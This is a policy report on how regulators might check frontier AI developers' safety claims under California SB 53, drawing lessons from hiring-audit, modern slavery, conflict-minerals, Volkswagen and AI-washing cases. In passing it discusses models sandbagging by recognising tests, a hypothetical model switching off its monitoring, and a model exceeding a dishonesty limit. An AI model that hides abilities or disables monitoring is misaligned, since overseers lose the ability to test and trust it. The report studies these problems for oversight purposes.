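Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can count the employers that complied but not the ones that didn't. When the researchers and the magazine publisher Consumer Reports wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of them said that the law did not apply to them. One said that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. That is a real effect of the law, but outsiders cannot tell it apart from evasion.

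The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants.

This problem should be smaller under SB 53 because there are only a few large frontier developers, and most are well known. But the developer still decides whether it has changed a model enough to need a new transparency report. If no report appears, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the developer broke the law or reasonably judged the change too small.

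The audits that employers did post were suspiciously favourable. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that many tools on the market score below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, but employers have a clear motive to do so. One continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant win a discrimination case worth much more.

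Even a published audit can reveal little. Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024, and many left out applicants whose race or sex the employer did not know. In the example above, suppose the tool had also rejected 20 women who had not stated their sex. The true selection rate for women would be 40 out of 120, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. The posted ratio of 0.8 would be calculated correctly from the available data but would still mislead readers.

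### The city's own checks

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's reviewers had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

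These 32 companies had already published something, so they were probably among the more diligent. To check the rest, the city relied mainly on complaints, and it received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the complaints line, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. The operator told one caller to complain to the accused employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Complaints would be a poor guide to violations even with a working phone line, because rejected applicants usually don't know that software rejected them.

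DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this answer is weak because the agency had barely looked. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations but declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up ways of finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found.

The city may still become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP now has a larger budget, more staff, a research and analytics division, and a commissioner who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Other legislatures have taken a lighter approach. Connecticut's new law on hiring software, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from Local Law 144 and requires notices but not bias audits, according to Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment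 Decisions* (2026).

### Modern slavery statements

Local Law 144 makes employers publish specific numbers, but the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 lets companies choose what to disclose. The act applies to businesses with an annual turnover of £36 million or more, according to Reed Smith's *What reforms to the Modern Slavery Act mean for organisations*. Each must publish a yearly statement of what it has done to keep slavery out of its operations and supply chains. The act suggests topics, such as training and risk assessment, but doesn't require companies to cover any of them.

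Osborne Clarke's *Why are fewer businesses setting goals to combat modern slavery?* points out that a company can also lawfully state that it has taken no steps against modern slavery. Parliament deliberately allowed this, hoping embarrassment would push companies to do better. The government can ask a court to order a company to publish a statement, but apparently it has never done so.

Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK Modern Slavery Act* (2021), the largest review, covers more than 16,000 statements over five years and found that 40% of companies persistently failed to comply. The Centre said many statements were general and ignored the risks of a company's own industry and region because the Modern Slavery Act doesn't require specific content. The Centre campaigns for stricter laws and wanted Parliament to replace the Act, but a smaller study by Lancaster University also found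 gaps. Of 100 companies on the London Stock Exchange's main market, ten had published no statement, Pinsent Masons reported. Only a third of the statements were clear and easy to read, according to Personnel Today.

A later Lancaster project tried to separate good writing from good practice. *We Scored Every FTSE 350 Modern Slavery Statement* (Gad and Young, 2026) used software to score the statements of Britain's largest listed companies. The average score was almost 90% for describing policies and commitments, but 37% for evidence that the company had carried them out. "We train our buyers to recognise forced labour" would help with the first score. To do well on the second, a company would need to add evidence such as "our buyers reported six suppliers last year, and four have since repaid their workers' recruitment fees".

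Technology companies had the widest gap, scoring only 22% for evidence. Makers of food and household goods had the narrowest, scoring 59%. Gad and Young note that investors watch that sector most closely, which may explain the difference. But those companies also buy from farms and factories where the risks are well documented, so they may have more to report. The scores also measure what companies wrote, and Gad and Young say companies often do more than their statements reflect. The two researchers were promoting their scoring tool to technology companies, so how alarming they make the results sound warrants some caution.

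The statements have not steadily improved with practice, either. Osborne Clarke, using government data, reports that the share of businesses that set goals in their statements fell from over three-quarters in 2023 to just over half in 2024–25.

Australia's 2018 act is stricter. It requires companies to cover set topics, including their risks, their actions and how they assess whether those actions work, according to *AIMS.au* (2025), a dataset of Australian statements. The act did not provide for fines. In 2022 the Human Rights Law Centre and its academic partners published *Paper Promises?*, a review of 102 early statements from industries with known risks. They found that 77% of the companies had not addressed all the mandatory topics. These were first attempts in difficult industries, so the figure may overstate the problem, but it shows that making topics mandatory does not ensure that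 companies address them.

### Conflict minerals

An American law required companies to address a harder factual question, and a great many of their responses were honest but did not answer it. A section of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 covers tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, which armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo have sold to pay for fighting. Companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, must ask where these minerals came from if their products need them. If the minerals may have come from Congo or a neighbouring country, the company must investigate further and file a report.

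The U.S. Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined a random sample of the first filings, from 2014. It estimated that 94% of the companies had investigated the source of their minerals, but 67% could not determine whether the minerals came from the region. None could determine whether the minerals had financed armed groups.

The statement "We investigated and could not determine the source" can be true and lawful but useless to the reader. It can also be the best that anyone could do, because a phone maker may be many suppliers removed from the mine. But in *Digging for Transparency* (2015), the campaign groups Global Witness and Amnesty International reviewed 100 of the reports and judged that nearly 80% fell short of the legal minimum, often because the company had not tried hard enough to trace the smelters that processed its minerals.

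A frontier developer has much less excuse for this kind of non-answer, because it owns the model and can test it. It could honestly write "we could not determine whether the model helps novices make a pathogen", but readers should then ask how hard it tried to find out.

The rule also shows how an audit requirement can encourage vague statements. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that the government could not force companies to state that their products had not been found to be "conflict free". The SEC's staff then announced that a company would need an independent audit only if it chose to call a product conflict free. Hardly any did in the first year. Because only the confident claim brought an audit, a careful lawyer would have recommended vagueness even to a company with clean supply chains. Illinois avoids this problem in its AI law by requiring an audit of every large developer,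 whatever it claims.

In 2017 the SEC's staff went further, saying they would not recommend action against companies that left out the detailed report. The Government Accountability Office found that the next year's filings were much the same. Companies evidently had other reasons to file, such as customers who asked for the information and the awkwardness of stopping. This is modest evidence that companies can keep disclosing without enforcement, though it does not show that the disclosures were any good.

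### Volkswagen's diesel cars

While the statements about slavery and minerals were mostly empty, Volkswagen's statements about its diesel emissions were false. To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer must obtain a certificate that the car meets pollution limits, and must describe any device that changes how the emission controls work. Manufacturers did most of the testing themselves, running the car on rollers in a laboratory and following a published driving pattern. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised this test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the emission controls fully on for the test and weakened them on the road.

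The laboratory results were therefore real measurements, and the paperwork could pass any check of whether a test had taken place. But the implication that the car behaved the same way outside the laboratory was false.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by using portable equipment to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, paid for the work. In the 2014 study, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit, which made it hard to argue that road tests were unfair to diesels in general.

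The cheating still took more than a year to come to light. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's air regulator tested the updated cars and found they still polluted too much. The state and federal regulators then refused to certify the company's 2016 diesels until it explained the results, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted what it had done. According to the facts it accepted in its 2017 guilty plea, an employee had told California officials about the trick a few weeks earlier, against supervisors' instructions, and about 40 employees had deleted thousands of documents. Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

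In 2015, California's regulators could obtain the product, measure it against a numeric standard in the law, and block sales until they got an answer. The state's Attorney General lacks these advantages under SB 53, though outsiders can at least retest the version of an AI model that is on sale.

EU law allowed software in diesel cars to reduce emission controls where necessary to protect the engine. Manufacturers read this exception loosely and used it to weaken the controls in cold or hot weather. Some software kept the controls fully on only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the exception could not justify software that would have to operate for most of the year under normal driving conditions, because the rule would then have little effect. A court could reason the same way about a developer that interpreted "release" or "long-range autonomy"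 so that its promised safeguard almost never applied.

One famous scandal can't show how common fraud is, because nobody can count the companies whose false test results went unnoticed.

### Exaggerated claims about AI

The SEC's cases against companies that exaggerated their use of AI, often called "AI washing", have the same selection problem. They are still the closest examples of a regulator proving that a statement about AI was false, though they concern claims to investors and clients, not safety claims. The table uses the SEC's orders and, for Nate, its complaint.

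| Company | Claim | Evidence against it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | Its AI used clients' own data to choose investments | It admitted to SEC examiners that it had not used the data and had no algorithm to do so | $225,000 fine, March 2024 |
| Global Predictions, an investment adviser | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not produce documents to support the claim | $175,000 fine, March 2024 |
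| Presto Automation, a supplier of drive-through ordering systems | Its AI removed the need for staff to take orders | The vast majority of orders needed human help | Order to stop, no fine, January 2025 |
| Nate, a shopping app | Its AI completed purchases without human help | Contract workers allegedly completed them by hand | Fraud charges against its founder, April 2025 |

Delphia and Global Predictions settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. In all four cases, the company had made a claim about a present fact, such as whether an algorithm existed. The SEC needed only records or an admission to disprove the claim, and didn't have to answer a difficult question about what AI can do.

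The SEC uncovered Delphia's false claims in a routine examination, which it can conduct at any registered investment adviser without first suspecting wrongdoing. Delphia admitted to examiners in 2021 that the claims were false and corrected some documents, but it kept making similar claims elsewhere until 2023.

Global Predictions got into trouble under a rule that has no equivalent in SB 53. An investment adviser may not advertise a material fact unless it reasonably believes it can substantiate the claim when the SEC asks, so missing records count against the company rather than hindering the regulator.

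The fines would be trivial for a frontier developer. They also fell on small companies with simple claims, perhaps more because those cases are easy to bring than because those companies exaggerate most.

### Which features went with better compliance?

One British law did achieve nearly complete publication. Since 2017, employers with at least 250 staff have had to report the gap between men's and women's pay by entering a fixed set of figures on a government website. The Equality and Human Rights Commission pursued employers that missed the first deadline, in spring 2018, and announced that August that every employer it had identified as covered had reported. The table compares this law with the others for which someone has counted compliance.

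| Law | Set content | Public register | Did officials pursue missing or poor statements? | What reviewers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Set statistics, no set format | No | Rarely | 18 of 391 employers posted an audit; unclear how many had to |
| UK modern slavery statements | No | Yes, but optional | No | 40% of companies persistently non-compliant |
| Australian modern slavery statements | Set topics | Yes | No fines available | 77% of a high-risk sample missed a mandatory topic |
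| US conflict-minerals filings | Set items, free text | Yes | Little sign of it | 67% could not determine the source |
| UK pay-gap reports | Set figures | Yes | Yes | Every identified employer reported |

The pattern suggests that prescribed content and a register work best when an official also pursues companies that ignore the requirements. But this is only a correlation across five laws, and the reviewers in each row measured different things. A pay gap is also much easier to report than a supply chain, because any payroll department can calculate it.

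Another advantage of set figures is that false ones can look odd. In December 2017 the *Financial Times* found that about one in twenty of the employers that had reported by then had submitted statistically improbable figures, such as an average and a median pay gap of exactly zero. Several employers corrected their reports. This kind of check would not work on a paragraph that calls a company "committed to fair pay" or a system card that calls a risk "low".

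A register mostly helps people find disclosures. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching employers' websites, and found that some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. They recommend a central repository, standard formats and a rule that preserves earlier versions. This would take little work for frontier AI, because a single official could read every framework published under SB 53 in a few weeks. By comparison, *AIMSCheck* (2025), a study of software that checks modern slavery statements, gives the expected number of statements as about 12,000 a year in the UK alone, far more than a small office could read.

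The evidence for inspection is better than a comparison of laws because the chain of events is known. An examination led to Delphia's admission, and road tests led regulators to Volkswagen. These cases show that inspection can expose a false statement, but not how many companies behave better because they expect to be inspected. In the New York audit, two teams looked at the same 32 companies and one found at least 17 times as many problems as the other, which shows that the quality of the inspection also matters.

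Penalties are the hardest feature to judge, because the laws with the worst results hardly used any. Britain may soon provide a better test. According to the Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026), a bill that reached the House of Lords on 18 November 2026 would rewrite the rules on modern slavery statements. Companies would have to cover six topics or explain why they had not taken the relevant steps, and a director would have to declare the statement accurate to the best of their knowledge and belief. Regulations could set fines of up to 1% of turnover or £1 million, whichever is higher, according to DLA Piper's *UK Modern Slavery Reporting* (2026). If the statements improve, researchers will still struggle to tell whether the fines were responsible, because the bill would also change the required content, the deadline and the director's duties.

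## What can regulators detect from documents and model tests?

A regulator can often detect a minimal statement or a loose reading of a requirement from documents and its own tests, but it will usually miss a carefully fabricated test. Regulators need a methodical approach to find even the easier cases, as New York City's weak checks on hiring audits showed.

The table sets out a five-step screening procedure, ordered roughly from cheapest to most expensive. Staff at the Attorney General's office or the Office of Emergency Services could carry it out. Outsiders could too, but without access to the confidential filings.

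| Step | Minimal statement | Loose reading | Fictitious statement | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the framework against the ten required topics | Only if a topic is missing | No | No | Padding under every heading |
| 2. Rewrite each commitment as a condition and an action | Yes | Shows which words allow one | No | Exact promises that nobody keeps |
| 3. Compare the developer's statements with each other | Sometimes, if an earlier version was more exact | Yes | Only if the statements conflict | A consistent lie |
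| 4. Compare the developer with its peers | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely, if a result looks improbable | Faults that the whole industry shares |
| 5. Retest the released model | No | Rarely | Misreported results, but not invented tests | What happened before the release |

### Reading the framework

The analyst should first save a dated copy of everything, because companies change these documents without notice. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and found nine files that a company had changed while keeping the same web address or version number. Two of the changes were material. Anthropic's changelog for its SB 53 compliance framework describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

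In about an hour, the analyst can check that the company has covered all ten topics and that every new model has a transparency report. This check would have caught xAI, which released Grok 4 in July 2025, before SB 53 became law, without publishing any safety tests (Fortune, 2025). It would not catch a company that wrote one empty sentence per topic.

Most of the detection happens in step 2, where the analyst rewrites each commitment in the form "if this happens, this person does that, by this date". Zhu's coding scheme lists useful details to look for: the commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how binding the verb is, what the company will disclose, and what happens after a bad result. An analyst can recognize "We assess risks where appropriate" as a minimal statement because it specifies almost none of these.

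Two analysts should do this separately. If their versions differ, the company's words probably allow more than one reading, and the regulator can ask which one the company uses before anything depends on the answer. If two analysts had done this with OpenAI's framework in January 2026, one might have written "if the model is High for cybersecurity" and the other might have added "and can act autonomously for long periods". The state would then have known about the ambiguity a month before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex.

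### Comparing the developer with itself and its peers

The system card is the natural document to compare with the framework. That comparison showed that xAI had released Grok Code Fast 1 even though the model exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty. Regulators can also compare passages within the card. xAI excused the result partly because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general-purpose assistant, according to a passage quoted in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on LessWrong. Yet in its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), xAI also wrote that the model "can be used as a general-purpose chat model", and gave this as its reason for running most of its usual tests. Both passages can be true, but an analyst can ask how many people did use the model that way.

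Earlier versions of the framework show what the company used to promise. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers. For eight of the revisions, the developer published some account of what it changed. A reader of those accounts could not have identified 252 of the 392 material changes (64%). The figure falls to 30% if a vague mention of the kind of commitment affected counts as disclosure. Across all twelve revisions, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to a companion document or a non-binding section.

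Developers also did not identify 70% of the changes that weakened safeguards, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened them. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels in the same revision that removed a numerical example from one of them.

Language models did much of Zhu's coding, and no other person coded the documents independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain. It is safer to conclude that an analyst should compare the two texts rather than rely on the changelog. Leaving a change out of the changelog is not in itself a false statement, and SB 53 requires a developer only to justify a material change, not to list what changed.

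Officials can use confidential filings to compare what a company tells the state with what it tells the public. Suppose a company's quarterly summary describes a model that switched off its monitoring, but the system card it published that month describes the monitoring as reliable. The Office of Emergency Services would have evidence of a possible false statement that no outsider could have noticed.

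Executives' public remarks are useful because executives speak less carefully than lawyers write. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. A mismatch that general would be weak evidence in court, so an analyst should look for remarks that contain a date, a number or the name of a test, such as Sam Altman's announcement that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached "high" for cybersecurity.

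Comparison with other companies works best for governance. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every governance criterion would score 75%, against a median of 20%, according to Stelling and colleagues. For risk analysis, it would score only 39%, against a median of 17%. Governance commitments, such as stating who can stop a release, don't require new science. Comparison doesn't help where most companies are weak. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, so a developer that didn't involve them would not stand out.

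### Retesting the released model

A regulator can buy access to a released model, as any customer can, and test it. If the developer reported that the model solved 10 of 100 hacking tasks, and the regulator's contractor finds that it solves 60 with the same settings, the regulator has reason to ask the developer for an explanation. Some tools for this kind of testing already exist. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a system for collecting evidence relevant to the EU's Code of Practice, with tests on cyberattacks, mass-casualty weapons, manipulation and loss of control. The system is meant for inspecting evidence, not for certifying that a model or company complies.

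The model on sale may differ from the one that the developer tested, because the developer may have since trained it further or added filters. A filter that blocks biology questions, for example, prevents the contractor from finding out what the model could do without it. To check the developer's claim, the regulator needs the tested version with its filters off, which only the developer can provide.

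Results also depend on how well testers draw out a model's abilities. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* page lists a dishonesty rate for one xAI model of 47% when it reasons before answering and 63% when it doesn't. xAI's limit was 50%, so a tester could get a result above or below it by changing one setting.

A model's score also depends on how testers count refusals. On one biology test, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave a deliberately safe answer to 30% of the questions, which lowered its score. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts such responses as successes so that refusals don't hide an ability. A tester who counted them as failures would get a lower score, even if nobody had lied. A contractor may also be unable to repeat the test, because OpenAI has never published the questions.

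A retest that finds more ability than the developer reported is better evidence that the report was wrong than a retest that finds less. Poor testing can easily miss an ability but is unlikely to find one the model lacks, unless the model has since trained on the test answers.

The hardest problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Stelling and colleagues warn that advanced systems might conceal dangerous abilities, known as sandbagging. A language model could learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to recognise the laboratory. The developer might then honestly publish a reassuring result, and a regulator who repeated the test would get the same one. Tests that closely resemble ordinary use are harder to recognise, but a worse result on them would show that the developer's test was poor,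 not that the developer had misreported its result.

### One commitment, from framework to question

Larkfield, an invented large developer, writes in its framework, "Before deploying a new model, external experts will assess its ability to assist with cyberattacks, and we will apply enhanced safeguards if that ability is significant." On Monday 15 June, it releases a model, Lark 4. In the system card, Larkfield states that external experts assessed Lark 4 for two weeks and found no significant ability.

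The sentence passes the topic check because it covers thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment. Rewriting it splits the commitment in two. A regulator can check the first part, "If Larkfield deploys a new model, external experts first assess its cyber ability." The second part, "If the ability is significant, Larkfield applies enhanced safeguards," is close to a minimal statement because Larkfield defines neither "significant" nor "enhanced". The two analysts also disagree about whether "deploying" includes use by Larkfield's own staff.

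Larkfield's other statements make this disagreement important. In last year's framework, it promised the assessment before "internal or external deployment". The changelog for the new version mentions only "clearer terminology". In a confidential summary for the first quarter, Larkfield told the state that its engineers had been using Lark 4 since 3 March. On Friday 5 June, the chief executive said on a podcast that "our outside testers get the model on Monday", which would have given them one week before the release instead of two.

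Three competitors name their outside testers and publish scores, while Larkfield does neither. A contractor retests Lark 4 and finds that it solves 22 of 40 hacking tasks. That is about as many as a competitor's model solves, and the competitor treats that model as dangerous. The result casts doubt on Larkfield's claim of "no significant ability", but Larkfield published no score to check it against.

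There may be an innocent explanation. The testers could have started with an earlier version in May, or the chief executive could have been talking about a different team. If asked whether it followed its framework, Larkfield would probably say it is confident that it complied. The regulator should instead ask for facts that would show which explanation is right: "Who outside Larkfield had access to Lark 4 for cyber testing between 1 March and 15 June, on which dates, and to which version of the model?"

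### Can a language model do the reading?

Reading every version of every framework this closely is slow, so regulators will be tempted to use AI. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) is the best direct test of this. The researchers used a language model to write 120 extracts from the technical documentation of invented AI systems, such as software for credit scoring. Three people with legal training then rated each extract from 1 to 5 for how likely the system was to comply with an article of the EU's AI Act. Ten language models did the same, and the researchers compared their ratings with the median human rating.

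| Model | Same rating as the experts | Too lenient | Too strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5% |
| o3 mini | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten models, scored all but seven extracts within one point of the experts. The experts agreed only moderately with each other, at 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and one extract received a 1 and two 5s from them. Some of the models' errors may therefore be defensible opinions. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh made it less lenient on average but moved its scores further from the experts' overall.

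These models are more than a year old, and newer ones would probably do better. Zhu used Claude models from 2026 to recode a sample of framework changes. Their answers matched the study's final codes almost perfectly on whether a change was material (0.94 and 1.00 on a similar scale), but agreement was only about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced it. So current models seem good at recognizing material changes but less reliable at judging whether the company announced them.

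Checkers can also fail in a new setting. *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on company accounts and found that instructions that suited one model did not necessarily suit another. Good performance also did not carry over to accounts under German law, probably because they were in German. The researchers' partners at the accounting firm PwC most wanted to avoid passing a text that broke the rules. A regulator might also accept more false alarms to avoid this error, but only if it has enough staff to investigate them.

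Marino and colleagues also worry that developers could write their documents to pass the check. A more basic limit is that neither people nor software can tell from a well-written document whether the test it describes took place. None of the 120 systems in Marino and colleagues' materials existed, yet the experts gave the extracts a median plausibility rating of 4 out of 5.

It makes sense to use a language model to find pairs of passages that seem to conflict and quote both, so an analyst can check them in a minute. Zhu required exact quotations for every coded change and checked them against the original documents, which guards against invented quotations but not against bad judgement.

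### How often do companies keep their commitments?

To judge how much to trust a screen, a regulator also needs to know roughly how many statements are false. Nobody has measured this for frontier developers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), few outsiders have assessed whether companies comply with their frameworks, partly because little information is public.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study, though it concerns older promises. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. The study broke these down into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company scored a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Two researchers separately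 scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6% of them. The whole team settled the rest.

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so these figures do not show that companies broke 47% of their promises. For most of the commitments, the companies had never promised to publish any evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its weights. Some of the high scores are also misleading. The average for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92%, but half of the companies made no models that produce either, and most of those companies got full marks because they had nothing to label.

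The method also relies on companies' own claims, so a company could have scored a point by publishing a convincing account of a test it never ran. The study is better evidence about vague commitments. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the scorers' disagreement to the wording of the commitments, and recommend that future ones specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them.

The complaints against OpenAI, xAI and Google don't give a rate either, because the Midas Project looked for violations and nobody has counted the statements it read and found accurate.

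### Why a flag is not proof

Without a measured rate, a regulator has to rely on assumptions. The table shows the results of screening 1,000 statements if 10% are false and the screen flags 70% of the false ones and 15% of the true ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| True | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| Total | 205 | 795 | 1,000 |

Of the 205 flagged statements, 70 (about 34%) are false. The other roughly two thirds are true, even though the screen classifies most statements correctly, because true statements far outnumber false ones.

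The result depends heavily on the assumed share of false statements. About 9% of the same screen's flags would be correct if 2% of statements were false, and about 67% would be correct if 30% were false.

A discrepancy that regulators correctly flag can have an ordinary cause. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August, and five days later the company corrected the results of four evaluations, including the honesty test MASK. An analyst who had saved both versions would have flagged all four changes. The original figures were apparently wrong, but a company that finds and announces its own mistake within a week has a good case that it acted in good faith.

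A 34% chance that a flagged statement is false is a good reason to ask the developer for documents, but it is too far below the civil standard of proof to justify suing. A request takes the developer little work if it concerns one test and a few dates, and the response provides a different kind of evidence from the documents that raised the suspicion. If the developer could not produce matching records for 90% of the false statements and 5% of the true ones, about 70 of the 205 flagged statements would remain, and roughly 90% of those would be false. Running a second language model over the same system cards would help much less, because it would tend to make the same mistakes as the first.

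The state's request should depend on what the screen found. If a test may be fictitious, the state should ask for access logs, contracts and the testers' report. It should sue if these records contradict the statement, or if they don't exist and the developer can't explain why. If the developer may have read a word in its framework loosely, the state should ask how it interpreted that word for earlier models and who approved the interpretation. It should sue if the better reading of the framework required more than the developer did, since good faith is no defence to that violation.

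With a minimal statement, by contrast, the evidence is already public. The state doesn't need internal records to show that a framework is empty, so it can ask the developer to rewrite it and, if the developer refuses, go to court over whether the document complies. The same applies to a missing transparency report, or to a system card in which the developer reports a result that its own framework plainly forbids.

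The screen did not flag the remaining 30 false statements. These are probably the most carefully written, and rereading them won't reveal that they are false. The state could ask developers for the records behind a few unflagged claims chosen at random, though SB 53 gives it no routine power to require them. The records would also give the state a first estimate of how common false statements are.

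## What can employees and independent auditors reveal?

Employees and auditors can expose an invented safety test that outside readers would miss, because they can check whether the test left any trace inside the company. California protects employees who report a false safety statement, but it does not yet require AI developers to give auditors access.

### What one employee can prove

Larkfield, the invented developer, states in its system card that external experts tested Lark 4 for two weeks before its release on 15 June. Suppose the test never happened. A security engineer at Larkfield set up accounts for the outside testers on 8 June, and a month later she notices that nobody ever logged in. She also has a message in which a manager tells a colleague to write "two weeks" because "that's what we said last time".

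If she reports this, the Attorney General has a reason to investigate and knows which log to demand. The log would contradict the system card, and the message would make it very hard for Larkfield to claim good faith. An analyst who screened only Larkfield's public documents might have doubted the dates but would not have found the message.

Her report alone would not settle the case, because the testers might have used a different system. The Attorney General would still want the testers' contract and their account of what they did.

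An employee can also show that a company adopted a loose reading at the last minute. If Larkfield's staff had always taken "deploying" to include internal use, and a lawyer first suggested otherwise at a meeting a week before the release, anyone who attended can describe it. Employees have less to add about a minimal statement, but they may know of detailed internal rules that the company chose not to publish.

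### Who can report, and to whom?

SB 53 gives special protections to "covered employees", those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, so people who test models for dangerous abilities should qualify. Many other people could know that nobody tested Lark 4. The table shows how SB 53 and California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, would probably treat them.

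| Person | What they might know | Covered employee under SB 53? | Protected by the general law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher who tests models for hacking ability | No outside results ever arrived | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer who manages the testers' accounts | Nobody logged in | Arguable | Yes |
| Accountant | Larkfield never paid the testers | No | Yes |
| Writer of the system card | A manager supplied the words "two weeks" | Probably not | Yes |
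| Self-employed outside tester | She never received the model | No | Generally not |

A covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" either that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk. She does not have to be right. An empty log would give her reasonable cause, but a rumour from another team probably would not.

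A covered employee can report a problem to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct it. She can also call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the state must keep the caller's identity and the employer's name confidential during the initial review.

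SB 53 does not protect employees who report to journalists or to watchdogs such as the Midas Project. It also does not cover reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which is odd because that office receives the confidential summaries about internal models and may be best placed to notice a lie in them. The general whistleblower law covers reports to government agencies, so it should protect employees who report to the office.

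Developers may not use a contract or policy to stop a covered employee from making one of these reports, so Larkfield could not rely on a confidentiality agreement to prevent one. Developers must also tell covered employees about their rights. They can do this by displaying a notice and giving equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or by informing covered employees in writing every year.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. An employee can use it if she believes in good faith that something is wrong, which is an easier test to meet than reasonable cause, and the company must update her monthly on its investigation. Her report could lead an honest company to correct its system card within weeks, but if the company is dishonest, it could warn the people who control the evidence. Anonymity is also weak protection when only three people can read the log. SB 53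 does not require employees to try the internal channel first, so the engineer could go straight to the state.

### If the company retaliates

Suppose Larkfield dismisses the engineer two months after her report and blames a reorganisation. If she shows that the report probably contributed to her dismissal, Larkfield needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. Its case would be good if it had listed her job among forty planned cuts before she reported anything, and poor if hers was the only job it cut.

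A lawsuit can take years, so SB 53 lets her ask for a temporary court order. The court must consider whether her treatment would frighten other covered employees into silence. The order stays in force during an appeal. If she wins the case, the court can make Larkfield pay her legal fees.

However, SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward. The SEC pays some whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. Even a 30% share of SB 53's maximum fine would be only $300,000 per violation, which may not make up for a damaged career in an industry with few employers. Much larger rewards would require much larger fines.

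### Did the amendments leave too few people protected?

The July 2025 version of SB 53 protected "employees and contractors of large developers", according to the California Assembly. The legislature removed contractors that September. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

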